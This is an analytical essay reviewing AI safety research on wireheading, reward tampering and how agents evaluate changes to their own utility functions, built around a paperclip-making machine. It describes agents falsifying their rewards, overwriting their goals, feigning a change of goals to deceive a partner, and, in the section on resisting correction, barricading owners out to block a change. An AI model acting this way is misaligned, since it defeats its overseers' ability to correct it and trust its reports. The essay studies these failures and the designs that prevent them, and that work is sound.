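The goal-seeker's utility halves with each step of delay. If it needs ten steps to meet its condition without the box, and the box could produce suitable observations in seven, it will use the box once P exceeds 2^(7−10), or one in eight. The prediction-seeker sets the box to show a simple, repetitive sequence that it can predict without error. The knowledge-seeker learns little about the outside world from a sequence it programmed itself, so it keeps the box switched off most of the time.

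The reward agent would end up less cut off from the world than the goal-seeker or the prediction-seeker. It can falsify its reward and leave the rest of its observations intact, so it still knows what is going on around it. The other two generally have to replace their observations, so they lose that knowledge.

Ring and Orseau conclude that the three agents that use the box are interested in some inner value and have no inherent interest in the environment. This is fair, but it follows from how they defined the agents. The goal-seeker's "goal" is a condition on its observations, so producing those observations achieves the goal. Their arguments, which they present as less rigorous than proofs, do not show that an agent with a goal about the world would use the box.

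A wireheading agent may still work to protect its reward. Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In the simple case they considered, the only possible replacement was a program that always took the same action and set the delusion box to show only zeros. The best policy for a reward agent with the box was then the same as for an agent whose only aim was to keep its original code, because once the reward agent has set the box to 1, it can lose reward only by losing its program. A machine that valued the number in its register might likewise write 2,000,000 there and then work hard to keep intruders out of the building.

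### Computing utility from a model of the world

Hibbard's proposed solution starts from how people seem to avoid deceiving themselves. He uses his own dogs as an example. He cannot see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on a mental model of the house and the dogs, built from earlier observations. Watching a film does not change this model, because he knows films are make-believe.

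A *model-based utility function* works in a similar way:

1. The agent records its history *h* of actions and observations.
2. It looks for the program *q* that best explains this history, choosing the one with the highest value of P(h | q) × 2^(−length of q). This favours programs that make the history likely, and among equally good explanations it favours the shorter one. The winning program is the agent's world model.
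3. It matches a description in its utility function to something in the model. Hibbard's example is a function that returns 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find the part of its model that stands for John Smith, and the part that stands for his health.
4. It works out how likely each possible sequence of hidden states *z* is, given the history, and averages their utilities:

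u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Suppose the clip machine has a closed crate that, according to its model, holds 50 clips with probability 0.9 and is empty otherwise. If nothing else in the factory contains clips, the utility is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 = 45, even if no clip appears in any of the machine's observations.

Hibbard tests the idea on two small artificial worlds. One has a switch that holds its position for four steps and is then reset at random. At each step, the agent guesses the switch's next position, and gets a utility of 1 if the guess matches the position in its world model. It can see the switch, but it can also overwrite what it sees with any value. If it doesn't overwrite what it sees, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the remaining one, averaging (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it always does, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5,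 so it chooses not to.

The agent in this example values accurate observation only as a means. Hibbard notes that in a world without chance, an agent that had learned an accurate model would place no extra value on further observation, so it would have no reason to avoid false observations or to seek them. He argues that the real universe is never perfectly predictable, so real agents would always have something to gain from observing it. This is a reasonable general expectation, but he supports it with two examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents.

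The method also needs designers who already know something about the world, because otherwise they cannot describe what the agent should look for. Even if they can, their description may match nothing in the learned model, or several things. The agent then either fails or keeps exploring to find a match.

### Whether the agent values only its model

Hibbard concedes that a utility function should ideally be computed from the actual state of the environment but cannot be. The clip machine's code reads data structures that are supposed to represent clips, not the clips themselves. One objection to the content reading is therefore that the machine may value only a model with many clips in it, which would be another kind of inner score.

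We can test the objection by giving the example machine an option E, in which it makes no clips and corrupts its own world model to wrongly show 1,000 clips. Before acting, the machine uses its current, accurate model to predict the results, which include an empty factory and a memory full of false records. Two different functions could evaluate that prediction.

| What the function counts | A: make 100 clips | E: corrupt the model |
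|---|---:|---:|
| Clips that will exist in the factory | 100 | 0 |
| Clips that the future model will show | 100 | 1,000 |

Both functions evaluate options using the machine's present model, and neither has direct access to clips, yet they choose different options. The function in the top row is about clips in the ordinary sense that it ranks a factory with clips above one with none, whatever the machine will later believe. Using a model to evaluate an outcome is therefore different from valuing what the model will contain.

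*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) makes this separation easier to see by giving the utility function two inputs: the actual history from which the agent learns its model, and the longer possible history it is evaluating. The agent therefore judges an imagined future with its current model. If it relearned its model from each imagined future, it might prefer one in which false observations would teach it a model that makes the world look better than it is.

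People face a similar choice in a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in which a machine offers the most pleasant delusions imaginable but takes its user out of real life. Everitt and Hutter observe that a reward agent would enter this "experience machine" and a utility agent would not. A person deciding whether to enter has only their own beliefs to go on, just as the clip machine has only its model, but they can still refuse because they believe their achievements inside would be unreal.

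The objection is right that the agent depends on its model. Hibbard gives the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself in the head while trying to dry its hair. Similarly, a clip machine whose model confuses staples with clips will fill the factory with staples. This behaviour fits two accounts of what the machine values. If it would stop once it learned to tell staples from clips, it is natural to say that it valued clips and had a false belief. If the description in its utility function fits staples just as well, better information will not stop it, and it valued something broader than clips.

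### When the model's categories change

A world model can also change so much that the utility function no longer applies to it. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls the states and objects in an agent's model its ontology. He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The stored utility function is unchanged but now refers to things the new model may not contain.

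De Blanc's solution is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one. If U is the utility function on old states and φ maps new states to old ones, the agent can evaluate a new state by applying U to its translation. The map may be uncertain, matching a new state to several old ones with different probabilities.

To choose φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that make the two models match as closely as possible. If the agent translates its present state from the new model into the old one, predicts an action's effect there, and translates the answer back, it should get nearly the same result as predicting the effect directly in the new model. The models should also predict similar observations after translation. De Blanc quantifies each mismatch using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and has a program search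 for the maps with the smallest total mismatch.

He tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five squares. The best map from ten runs of the search matches each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It matches the middle square with the old second and third, with a probability of about one half each. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and all the other squares get 0, as most people would expect.

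This case is easy because the agent can see the ends of the corridor. Suppose the goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares. De Blanc's map would give the new fourth square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. That is right if the programmers wanted the agent next to the right-hand end, but wrong if they wanted it on the third square from the left. They never had to choose, because in a four-square corridor both goals describe the same square.

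What an agent's present utility function ranks highly is therefore an incomplete account of what the agent values. The function ranks states of a particular model, so after a major change in the model, the agent's choices also depend on the rule for translating the function to the new one. Two machines could store the same clip counter and end up pursuing different goals because they translated it differently. De Blanc calls his rule ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and the search it requires becomes impractical for large ones.

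A utility function defined over the agent's inputs avoids the problem, because the set of possible inputs stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc mentions this solution but finds it unsatisfactory, since designers care about changes in the world and a reward signal is only a proxy for them. The score reading does have an advantage here, because "a high number on this input" may remain well defined when "many paperclips" does not. That makes a score easier to specify as a goal, but it gives us no reason to think that a machine with a clip counter values its score.

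### Whether wireheading shows that we mistook the goal

In a 2014 survey, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concluded that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for rational, self-improving optimisers above a certain level of capability, though he noted that many people expected such machines to choose not to wirehead. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes the problem differently. In its example, an AI has a final goal X and an internal memory unit, the "utilometer", that measures its progress on X. The AI discovers that it can raise the reading more easily by manipulating the utilometer than by promoting X.

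They point out that an agent that valued X would judge this plan by X, and so would normally reject it. They conclude that if the AI does tamper, we were mistaken about its final goal, and it was pursuing X only as a means of maximising the number in the utilometer.

This is compatible with Yampolskiy's earlier conclusion. Miller and colleagues themselves call wireheading a real concern, and correcting the description of the machine's goal does not stop the machine from wireheading. Designers who want paperclips still need to know how to build a machine that values paperclips rather than a score that usually rises with the number of paperclips. The reply restates their problem as how to give the machine the right goal in the first place.

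It is less clear that the reply explains the machine's behaviour. If we call a machine a clip maximiser because it makes clips, and then a score maximiser because it tampers with its register, we have only updated our summary of what it does. If it next abandoned the register and began polishing the floor, we could say it had wanted a polished floor all along. A goal we assign only after seeing the behaviour can fit any behaviour, much like a utility function that gives 1 to whatever history actually occurs.

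The reply is more substantive when the machine's design supports it in advance. Everitt and Hutter describe a chess agent whose designers can't write down the right utility function. The agent has several candidate functions and treats each reward as evidence about which is correct. Suppose it gives a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that losing is worth 1. If it loses on purpose and makes its sensor report 1, only the function that values losing at 1 fits the evidence. The agent foresees that it will then value the loss at 1, so it prefers this plan to an honest result worth 0.

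Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent always gives actions the same values as a plain reward agent. After a reward *r* in a state *s*, the only candidate utility functions left are those that assign *r* to *s*, so the average value of the state is *r*. Anyone who worked through this algebra could predict the tampering before the agent had access to its sensor. In this case, "it was really maximising reward" identifies a cause in the design, and the designers were mistaken about what they had built. Everitt and Hutter remove the incentive to tamper by limiting the agent to actions whose predicted rewards agree with what its candidate functions lead it to expect.

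Tampering by itself is weaker evidence that an agent values its score, because an agent can tamper by mistake. A machine that values clips might wrongly believe that its register controls the speed of a second clip factory. It would write 2,000,000 there, find that no more clips appeared, and go back to bending wire, which a machine that valued its score would have no reason to do.

Miller and colleagues also assume that the agent's final goal never changes, which is doubtful for the kind of system Pei Wang described, in which goals change through learning. Such a system might at first treat a high score as a sign that it had made clips, then, after years of getting high scores for making clips, come to pursue the score for its own sake. It would then be wrong to say that the system had never valued clips.

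## Which utility function judges a change of utility function

Writing to the register leaves the example machine's clip counter in place, whereas option B replaces the counter with a function that returns 1,000,000 for every outcome. To compare B with making clips, the machine could use either its current counter (F0) or the replacement (F1). B is worth nothing by F0 and 1,000,000 by F1. According to a standard argument in AI safety, a capable machine would use F0 for the comparison and would therefore keep F0 as its counter.

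### The argument for keeping a final goal

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is to protect their utility functions. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist talks it into wanting to burn them. From then on it works against its original goal. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason now to prevent changes to them.

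The argument has four premises:

1. The agent ranks its options by how well their predicted outcomes do under F0, its present utility function.
2. It foresees that if it replaces F0 with F1, its later self will act on F1.
3. A later self that acts on F1 will achieve less, by F0, than one that acts on F0.
4. Replacing F0 has no side effect good enough, by F0, to make up for that loss.

It follows that the agent ranks replacing F0 below keeping it.

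The claim that a later self would achieve less is usually plausible, because a planner with a different goal will produce many clips only by luck or where the two goals overlap. The claim fails if F1 merely counts clips in thousandths, in which case the agent has no reason to object to the change. Any loss can be very large because, as Omohundro points out, a system that changes its own software changes everything it will do afterwards. He therefore expects such systems to study themselves closely before editing anything. He also expects them to write out goals that their designers left implicit in an algorithm, since later versions will modify themselves too and can serve the present goals only if those goals are clear.

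Bostrom limits the argument to final goals and considers preserving them in a sense more fundamental than survival. A clip-making program that copied itself to a better computer could let the original be erased without reducing the number of clips made. If the original survived but its utility function counted staples instead, it would be no use for making clips.

### The paperclip figures

In the 2012 exchange, the commenter who defended goal preservation gave a numerical example. A paperclip maximiser has just upgraded its planning methods, after proving that the new ones would still serve its goal. It now considers replacing its utility function, F0, with one that values stored energy, which it has so far wanted only for making paperclips. It predicts that once it has used up the galaxy, there will be 10^32 paperclips if it keeps F0, or 10^30 paperclips and 10^30 megajoules of stored energy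 if it switches.

F0 returns the number of paperclips, so keeping F0 scores a hundred times higher under F0 than changing it. The energy adds nothing to that score, because nobody will turn it into paperclips.

The commenter did not define F1 exactly or say how much energy would remain without the switch. Suppose that F1 counts megajoules and that a machine keeping F0 would use up all its energy.

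| Function used to compare the plans | Keep F0 | Switch to F1 | Better plan |
|---|---:|---:|:---:|
| F0: number of paperclips | 10^32 | 10^30 | Keep |
| F1: megajoules of stored energy | 0 | 10^30 | Switch |

A new function can give its own adoption a lower score than keeping the old one. If F1 added clips and megajoules together, switching would score 2 × 10^30 and keeping F0 would score 10^32, so even by F1 the machine should have kept F0. A megajoule would have to count for more than 99 clips for switching to score higher.

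### Whether the argument assumes a goal of never changing goals

The opponent accepted these figures, but objected that they show only what an agent does if it already has the goal of keeping its goals stable. The opponent added that a machine that understood itself might not have that goal.

The commenter replied that F0 counts clips and contains nothing about goals. The machine rejects the switch because it would lead to fewer clips. This is right. If rewriting F0 would lead to 10^33 clips, the paperclip maximiser would accept the rewrite, so keeping its goals cannot have been its overriding goal.

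The commenter also mentioned a well-known thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to commit murder. Gandhi refuses because he opposes murder and expects the pill to lead to murders. The opponent took the example to be about the ethics of changing someone's goals, and doubted that it applied to machines. But Gandhi's reasoning doesn't depend on any special human attachment to constancy, so a machine that opposes a shortage of clips can reason the same way about a new utility function.

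A harder version of the objection is that an agent could measure its final goal against something else. The opponent suggested efficient use of matter and energy, resilience to natural disasters, and the chance of surviving the end of the universe. The commenter asked why a paperclip maximiser would care about any of these except as a way to get more clips. On this view, a final goal is by definition the agent's highest criterion, so the agent has nothing further to measure it against.

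This answer settles the question for an agent that evaluates everything with F0, but the opponent was asking whether an agent that understood itself would still do that. An agent running the decision loop would. When the machine reads its own code, it learns true things about itself, including that it could run on a different function. These new beliefs change its predictions of what each plan will do, but not the function it applies to those predictions. To swap F0 for an easier function, the machine would need another component that ranks utility functions and controls which one it uses.

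Suppose the agent has such a component, which ranks utility functions by how many units of utility each would provide. The commenter replied that an agent like this might as well switch to caring about nothing. This is a serious problem for the opponent, who imagined an agent giving up paperclips for a more achievable goal. No achievable goal can match a function that returns the highest possible number whatever happens, so this agent would never settle on jellyfish or black holes.

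A utility function that always returns 0 and one that always returns 1,000,000 represent the same preferences, because each gives every outcome the same value. Yet the agent would much rather have the one that returns 1,000,000. This is a strange way to improve one's goals, but a programmer could build a machine that worked like this.

### Three ways to evaluate a change

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines such a machine precisely and compares it with two others. In its model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. The agent can always keep its current one. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before it, where γ is between 0 and 1.

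Let u₁ be the agent's present utility function, u₂ the function that its next action leaves in place, and so on. Let h₁ be the history up to the end of the first step, h₂ the history up to the end of the second, and so on. In slightly simplified notation, the three kinds of agent give a plan these values:

V_hedonistic = E_same[u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …]

V_ignorant = E_same[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …]

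V_realistic = E_changed[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …]

E_same is an average over the futures the agent predicts if it assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions. E_changed is the same kind of average, but the agent predicts each later action from the policy it will have by then. The hedonistic agent evaluates each step with the utility function it will have after that step. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function throughout but overlooks that a change to itself will change its behaviour. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function but takes the change in behaviour into account.

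To apply these to option B, suppose the example machine works every day and γ is 0.9. F0 gives each day a utility of 0.001 per clip made, so a day with 100 clips is worth 0.1, and making 100 clips every day is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 in total. Utilities cannot exceed 1 in this model, so the replacement function returns 1 instead of 1,000,000. A machine with that function rates every outcome equally, and we can suppose that it stops work. The table also includes B+, a variant in which the machine overwrites its function without losing the first day's production.

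| Agent | A: keep F0 and make clips | B: overwrite F0, no clips that day | B+: overwrite F0, 100 clips that day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hedonistic | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Realistic | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic machine expects a utility of 1 every day after overwriting F0, for a total of 10. The ignorant machine expects to keep making clips after the change, so it avoids B only because it loses a day's work, and it is indifferent between A and B+. The realistic machine predicts that it will stop working, so it rejects both B and B+.

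Everitt and colleagues prove a general result about each agent:

- For a hedonistic agent, it is optimal to install the function that always returns 1, whatever else the agent does. No plan can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and this one reaches that limit. The result still holds if the agent correctly predicts how it will behave after the change.
- For an ignorant agent, two plans that differ only in a self-modification have the same value. It may therefore rewrite itself for no reason, or damage its own circuits.
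- If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, then every policy it goes on to adopt will choose actions that are just as good, by u₁, as those the original would have chosen.

The proof about realistic agents works one step at a time. Suppose the agent could install a policy that would choose worse actions, measured by u₁, after some possible observation. In the model, the agent must give every observation a probability above zero, so installing this policy has a lower expected value than keeping the original. An agent that picks the best action will not install it. The same reasoning applies at the next step.

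A realistic agent may still edit itself, for example to run faster, as long as the edit does not reduce its utility as measured by u₁. Hibbard had shown earlier that such an agent has at least one optimal policy that involves no self-modification. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, which matters more for safety because designers want to know that nothing can go wrong.

The paper's own example is a program that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. The program discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic program enters the command, and might then care only about surviving and stopping anyone from changing the function back. It might also not mind being switched off, and Everitt and colleagues leave open which would happen. A realistic program expects that it would play worse chess afterwards,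 so it leaves the command alone. (The theorem covers only changes to the function, so the program might still tamper with the reports it receives about the game.)

These definitions fill in what both sides left unstated in 2012. The opponent was describing something close to a hedonistic agent, and the commenter a realistic one. The example machine is hedonistic under the location reading and realistic under the content reading.

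### Agents that resist correction

Keeping F0 is not always good, because the agent's designers may have got it wrong. Suppose the machine's owners decide they need staples instead of clips, and plan to replace the clip counter tomorrow. The machine can spend today making clips or building a barricade that will keep the owners out permanently.

A realistic machine assigns a value of 0.1 to a day of clips followed by staples. It assigns 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to building the barricade, because it loses one day and then makes clips forever, so it builds the barricade. An ignorant machine expects to go on making clips either way, so it assigns 1 to working normally and 0.9 to the barricade. It carries on working, and the owners can make their change.

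Everitt and colleagues count this resistance as a drawback of realistic agents. Another drawback arises if designers want an agent to start with a rough utility function and improve it as it learns. A realistic agent would have reason to stop this learning, since its later utility functions would lead to actions that score worse by its current one. It might also remove any part of its program that makes it explore, if exploring lowers its expected utility.

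Everitt, Hutter and colleagues applied these ideas to reinforcement learning in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (*Synthese*, 2021). The reward function is the rule that calculates a reinforcement-learning system's rewards, and a capable system may be able to change it. In what they call "current reward function" designs, the agent predicts the outcome of each plan and evaluates it with its present reward function. If a plan would install a new function that gives higher rewards, the agent doesn't count those higher rewards in the plan's favour.

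These designs come in two versions. In one, the agent takes into account that a different reward function would change its later behaviour, so it has a reason to protect the present one, like a realistic agent. In the other, the agent plans as if its later selves would go on following the present function, so it has no reason to change or protect it. This makes the agent easier to correct, but it also means that the agent will not take care to avoid accidental changes to its reward function, as the ignorant machine illustrates.

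### Which programs the argument applies to

Everitt and colleagues remark that the claim that a realistic agent scores well on u₁ is nearly tautological, because the agent's value function measures expected u₁. The argument for goal preservation is similar. Its first premise is that the agent uses F0 to rank its options, including the option of replacing F0. The rest is fairly easy to accept if that premise is true, but the argument cannot show that it is true of a particular program.

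The contents of memory do not show it either. The hedonistic, ignorant and realistic machines all start with the same clip counter in U and would all make clips every day if they could not modify themselves. They could all naturally be called "paperclip maximisers", so that label does not help us predict how each would respond to option B.

High intelligence does not guarantee that an agent will become realistic. Omohundro expects almost every powerful system to converge on a single architecture, because a system that examines itself will want to remove irrationalities that waste its resources. This may well apply to an agent with circular preferences, but the hedonistic machine has none. It consistently maximises one quantity, and overwriting F0 already gives that quantity its highest possible value, so by that standard the machine gains nothing by becoming realistic. More intelligence would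 only help it find the overwrite sooner. The ignorant machine also has no reason to reform, because it calculates that changing itself makes no difference.

An agent that judges every change by F0 can still lose F0 by mistake. The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each self-modification will do. A real program that rewrote a large part of its own code might introduce an error into its clip counter without noticing. Everitt and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption next.

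### When the present function favours a change

Even an agent that judges by F0 will sometimes change it, because the change may have good side effects. Omohundro gives three cases, which all arise because the utility function is a physical object as well as a rule. First, the function may refer to itself. If an agent's utility is the length of time for which its stored function has the value zero, it does best to overwrite that function. He calls this case obscure and says we are unlikely to want to build such an agent. Second, if the function takes up a lot of memory, the agent may delete parts that it never expects to use. Third, in a case he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent might commit itself to revenge by adding a desire for it to its utility function, then show this to its enemies so that they leave it alone.

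Bostrom gives a similar list and adds that an agent may have reason to adopt certain goals because others prefer it to have them. An agent may also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming motivated by compassion.

None of these cases contradicts the theorem about realistic agents, because its assumptions exclude them. The theorem assumes that self-modifications do not directly affect either utility or what the agent observes, and that memory uses no resources. Those assumptions are reasonable for a machine working alone, but much less so for one that deals with people or other machines that can inspect its code.

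According to Miller and colleagues, such an agent would change its utility function only if it expects to do better, by its old function, with the new one. They think this will usually require that the agent cares how others treat it and that others can at least partly observe its utility function.

Miller and colleagues argue that an agent can sometimes do better by F0 if it adopts F1 than if it keeps F0 and behaves as F1 recommends, because the change of function is itself the useful behaviour. In their example, a villain with a brain scanner threatens to shoot you and destroy everything you value unless you change your utility function. Behaving as if you had changed it would not be enough, because the scanner would show that you had not.

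Suppose that, with probability p, someone will destroy the paperclip maximiser before it has made any clips unless it switches to valuing stored energy. Using the 2012 figures, keeping F0 yields (1 − p) × 10^32 clips on average, and switching yields 10^30. Judged by F0, the machine should therefore switch only when p is greater than 0.99.

Promises can have the same effect as threats. Suppose Alice can deliver enough wire for 100 clips, and wants 20 of the clips in return, to melt down. The machine would get 80 clips by F0 if it kept the deal, 100 if it took the wire and gave her nothing, and none if she refused to deliver. Once it has the wire, it does better by not giving her the clips. Alice can read its utility function, so she foresees this and keeps her wire.

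Suppose the machine adopts a function that counts clips but subtracts 50 for a broken promise. Paying is then worth 80 and cheating only 50, so the machine will pay and Alice will deliver. Judged by F0, changing the function is worth 80 clips. The machine might do better by pretending to have changed. If Alice would detect the pretence with probability q, pretending is worth (1 − q) × 100 clips, which is more than 80 only if q is below 0.2. This assumes that the machine would cheat if it kept F0. Miller and colleagues leave aside which decision theory the agent follows, and on some theories it might keep its word without changing its function.

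In a stranger case, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies, so it publicly adopts a function that assigns enormous disutility to green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it. This outcome is very bad by the new function but very good by the old one, which counts paperclips of any colour.

### Whether it is rational to change one's basic preferences

Philosophers discussed such changes before AI researchers did. *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (MacIntosh, 1992) considers a nuclear power that wants to minimise harm. Its enemy will attack unless it expects retaliation. But retaliating after an attack would only add to the harm, so the country would not retaliate, and the enemy knows this.

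The philosopher David Gauthier's solution was that the country can rationally adopt a disposition to retaliate, and that retaliating is then rational even though it does not best satisfy the country's preferences. MacIntosh instead proposes that the country should come to prefer retaliation for its own sake. In his example, this preference prevents 100 harms with probability 0.99 and results in 100 harms with probability 0.01, so its expected value is 99 − 1 = 98 (he gives 97.9). He compares this with a value of 50 for refraining from retaliation, which would certainly cause 50 harms. Adopting the new preference and later retaliating then each best satisfy the preferences the country has when it makes that choice.

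He thinks the same solution works for some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating but each does better by betraying the other. If each can see what the other will base their choice on, and can change what they base their own on beforehand, they may have reason to acquire preferences that make them cooperate.

One objection is that the country wanted the new preference only to prevent harm, and should drop it once an attack shows that it has failed. MacIntosh replies that this confuses the reason for acquiring a preference with what the preference is for. The country acquired the preference to prevent harm, but it now prefers retaliation as an end. Only its present preferences could justify dropping the new one, and these favour retaliating. He does suggest narrowing the preference to attackers whom the threat could have deterred.

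His account also addresses the demand for a higher criterion by which to judge F0. The philosopher Gregory Kavka objected that if we can justify a preference only by showing that it serves an earlier one, we never reach a final justification. MacIntosh answers that a basic preference can matter to someone without being justified. Keeping it is reasonable as long as no other preference would serve it better. A paperclip maximiser can therefore have a reason to replace F0 even if it never had a reason to adopt it.

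This also means F0 governs only the decision to replace it. The machine will use F1 to judge later changes, and the results can score badly under F0. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each adopting a function that gives half its weight to clips and half to tacks. They then meet a powerful machine whose utility function rewards tacks and penalises clips, and which threatens war unless they adopt that function. Suppose war would leave 100 clips and 100 tacks, and giving in would leave 300 tacks and no clips. Their shared function scores war at 100 and giving in at 150, so they give in. The original paperclip maximiser now has a function that penalises paperclips, although it judged each change by the function it had at the time.

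The machine could have guarded against this by adding a clause to its new function forbidding any further change that would be worse according to F0. But the thumbtack maximiser entered the alliance because it believed that its partner had really come to value tacks. A partner that still judges every future change by its old function is harder to trust, so the clause might have prevented the alliance.

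## How an agent can refer to its own stored function

Whether the example machine keeps its clip counter depends on how its program uses the cell U. The program could read U before comparing any plans and evaluate all of them with the function it finds there. Or it could predict which function each plan would leave in U and evaluate the plan with that function. A programmer could describe either program as "maximise the function in U".

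### Two programs

In this pseudocode, *w* is a predicted future, including what it would leave in the machine's memory.

```
NOW PROGRAM
f = copy of the function that U holds now
for each available plan p:
    w = predicted future if the machine carries out p
    value of p = f(w)
carry out the plan with the highest value

THEN PROGRAM
for each available plan p:
    w = predicted future if the machine carries out p
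    f = the function that U holds in w
    value of p = f(w)
carry out the plan with the highest value
```

For option B, both programs predict a factory with no clips and a cell U holding a function that returns 1,000,000 for every outcome. The Now program applies the clip counter to this prediction and gets 0. It gets 100 for option A, so the machine makes clips. The Then program instead applies the new function from the predicted cell U and gets 1,000,000, so the machine overwrites U. The two programs make the same predictions and start with the same function in memory, but the Now program follows the content reading and the Then program follows the location reading.

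Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, the preprint of their *Synthese* paper, express this difference with a single subscript. Let S_t be the state of the world at time *t*, Θ_t the reward function in place at that time, and *k* the time at which the agent chooses. The agent adds up one of these quantities over all later times:

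Then: Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

Now: Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

In one example, an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One setting determines whether each rock is worth +1 or −1, and another does the same for diamonds. The agent can flip a setting by standing on its square. The designers want diamonds, but the settings initially reward rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the settings.

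An optimal Then agent sets both settings to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds. An optimal Now agent leaves the settings alone. A realistic Now agent also avoids the user and collects rocks, while an ignorant one does not avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

The two programs also respond differently to accidents. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a power surge tonight will damage U, so that its function returns 1,000 for every outcome. The machine will make 100 clips tomorrow if U is intact and, we assume, none if it is damaged. A surge protector would prevent the damage but use enough wire for 5 clips.

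| Program | No protector | Protector | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|:---:|
| Now | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 | 95 | Protector |
| Then | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 190 | 95 | No protector |

The top row assumes the machine is a realistic agent. An ignorant agent would assign a value of 100 to having no protector and would go without one.

If the surge happens anyway, the Now program does not help. The next morning it reads U again, copies the damaged function, and gives all four options a value of 1,000. It uses the same function only within a single round of planning. A machine with "count the clips" written into its planning step would never read U, so it would keep making clips, but a surge could damage that step too.

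### Content, location and description

Suppose one bodyguard has orders to protect whoever is president, and a second has orders to protect the woman who is president now. They do the same work until she loses an election. But if the first bodyguard were ruthless, he could make his job easier by getting a recluse who never leaves his bunker elected. That would not help the second bodyguard. The Then program's choice of option B is the same kind of trick.

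A program can specify a function in similar ways:

- By content: the instructions spell the function out, as in "count the clips".
- By location: the instructions specify where to find it, as in "the function in U". This is incomplete until someone adds a time.
- By description: the instructions give a condition for the function to meet, as in "the function my owners would choose if they knew the price of steel", or "what my designers meant". The program may have to investigate which function meets it.

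A location is really a simple description, since being in U is also a condition that a function can meet.

Philosophers of language have studied a similar distinction. Saul Kripke coined the term "rigid designator" for an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists, and never picks out anything else (*Rigid Designators*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). "Hesperus", a name for Venus, is one. "The brightest object in the evening sky apart from the moon" also picks out Venus, but it isn't rigid, because it would have picked out Mars if cosmic dust had dimmed Venus enough. It can also pick out different things at different times, for instance when a passing comet outshines Venus.

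The futures that a planner compares are like possible worlds. In the Now program, *f* refers to the same function in every future, just as the name "Hesperus" refers to the same object in every possible world. The Then program uses the description "the function in U", which can refer to different functions in different futures, as "the brightest object in the evening sky" can refer to different objects in different worlds.

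When we describe an imaginary world, we use words with our own meanings, even if people in that world use them differently. If everyone used the word "leg" for tails as well, a horse would still have four legs, though people would say it had five. Likewise, the Now program can use the function U holds now to evaluate a future in which U holds a different one.

Kripke's account of how names refer also fits the Now program. As Jubien (1998) summarises it in *Kripke, Saul Aaron (1940–)*, someone links a name to a thing when introducing the name, and later uses refer to that thing because a causal chain connects them to the introduction, whether or not the thing still fits some description. The Now program uses the description "the function in U" once, to pick out the function it copies, and that function need not stay in U.

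But on the next round the program reads U again. A better comparison here is with indexicals, words such as "I", "you" and "now". The philosopher David Kaplan distinguished the constant rule for using such a word from what the word picks out on a particular occasion. The rule for "you" is roughly "the person I am speaking to". If a host tells a guest "You might have been late", "you" refers to that guest, even when they are imagining a case where someone else came to the door. Similarly, "the function in U now" picks out one function in each round, which the program applies to every future, but in the next round the same line of code may pick out another.

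The analogy between the variable *f* and a name fails in other respects. A name carries no description of its bearer, so nobody could work out the size of Venus from the word "Hesperus". The variable, however, contains the function's instructions, which the program runs. Names also depend on speakers intending to use them as others have, whereas copying a file requires no such intention. Most importantly, a theory of reference explains what a term picks out, not what anyone wants, so the floor-sweeping robot could refer rigidly to a clip counter and still do nothing about clips.

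*Morality as Fixed Computation* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates the distinction with two calculators. When someone presses "2 + 3", one is built to compute 2 + 3, and the other is built to compute what it will output. Any number the second calculator outputs is correct, because outputting it makes it correct. The Then program is similarly unconstrained, because the function it installs also becomes the standard for judging that choice.

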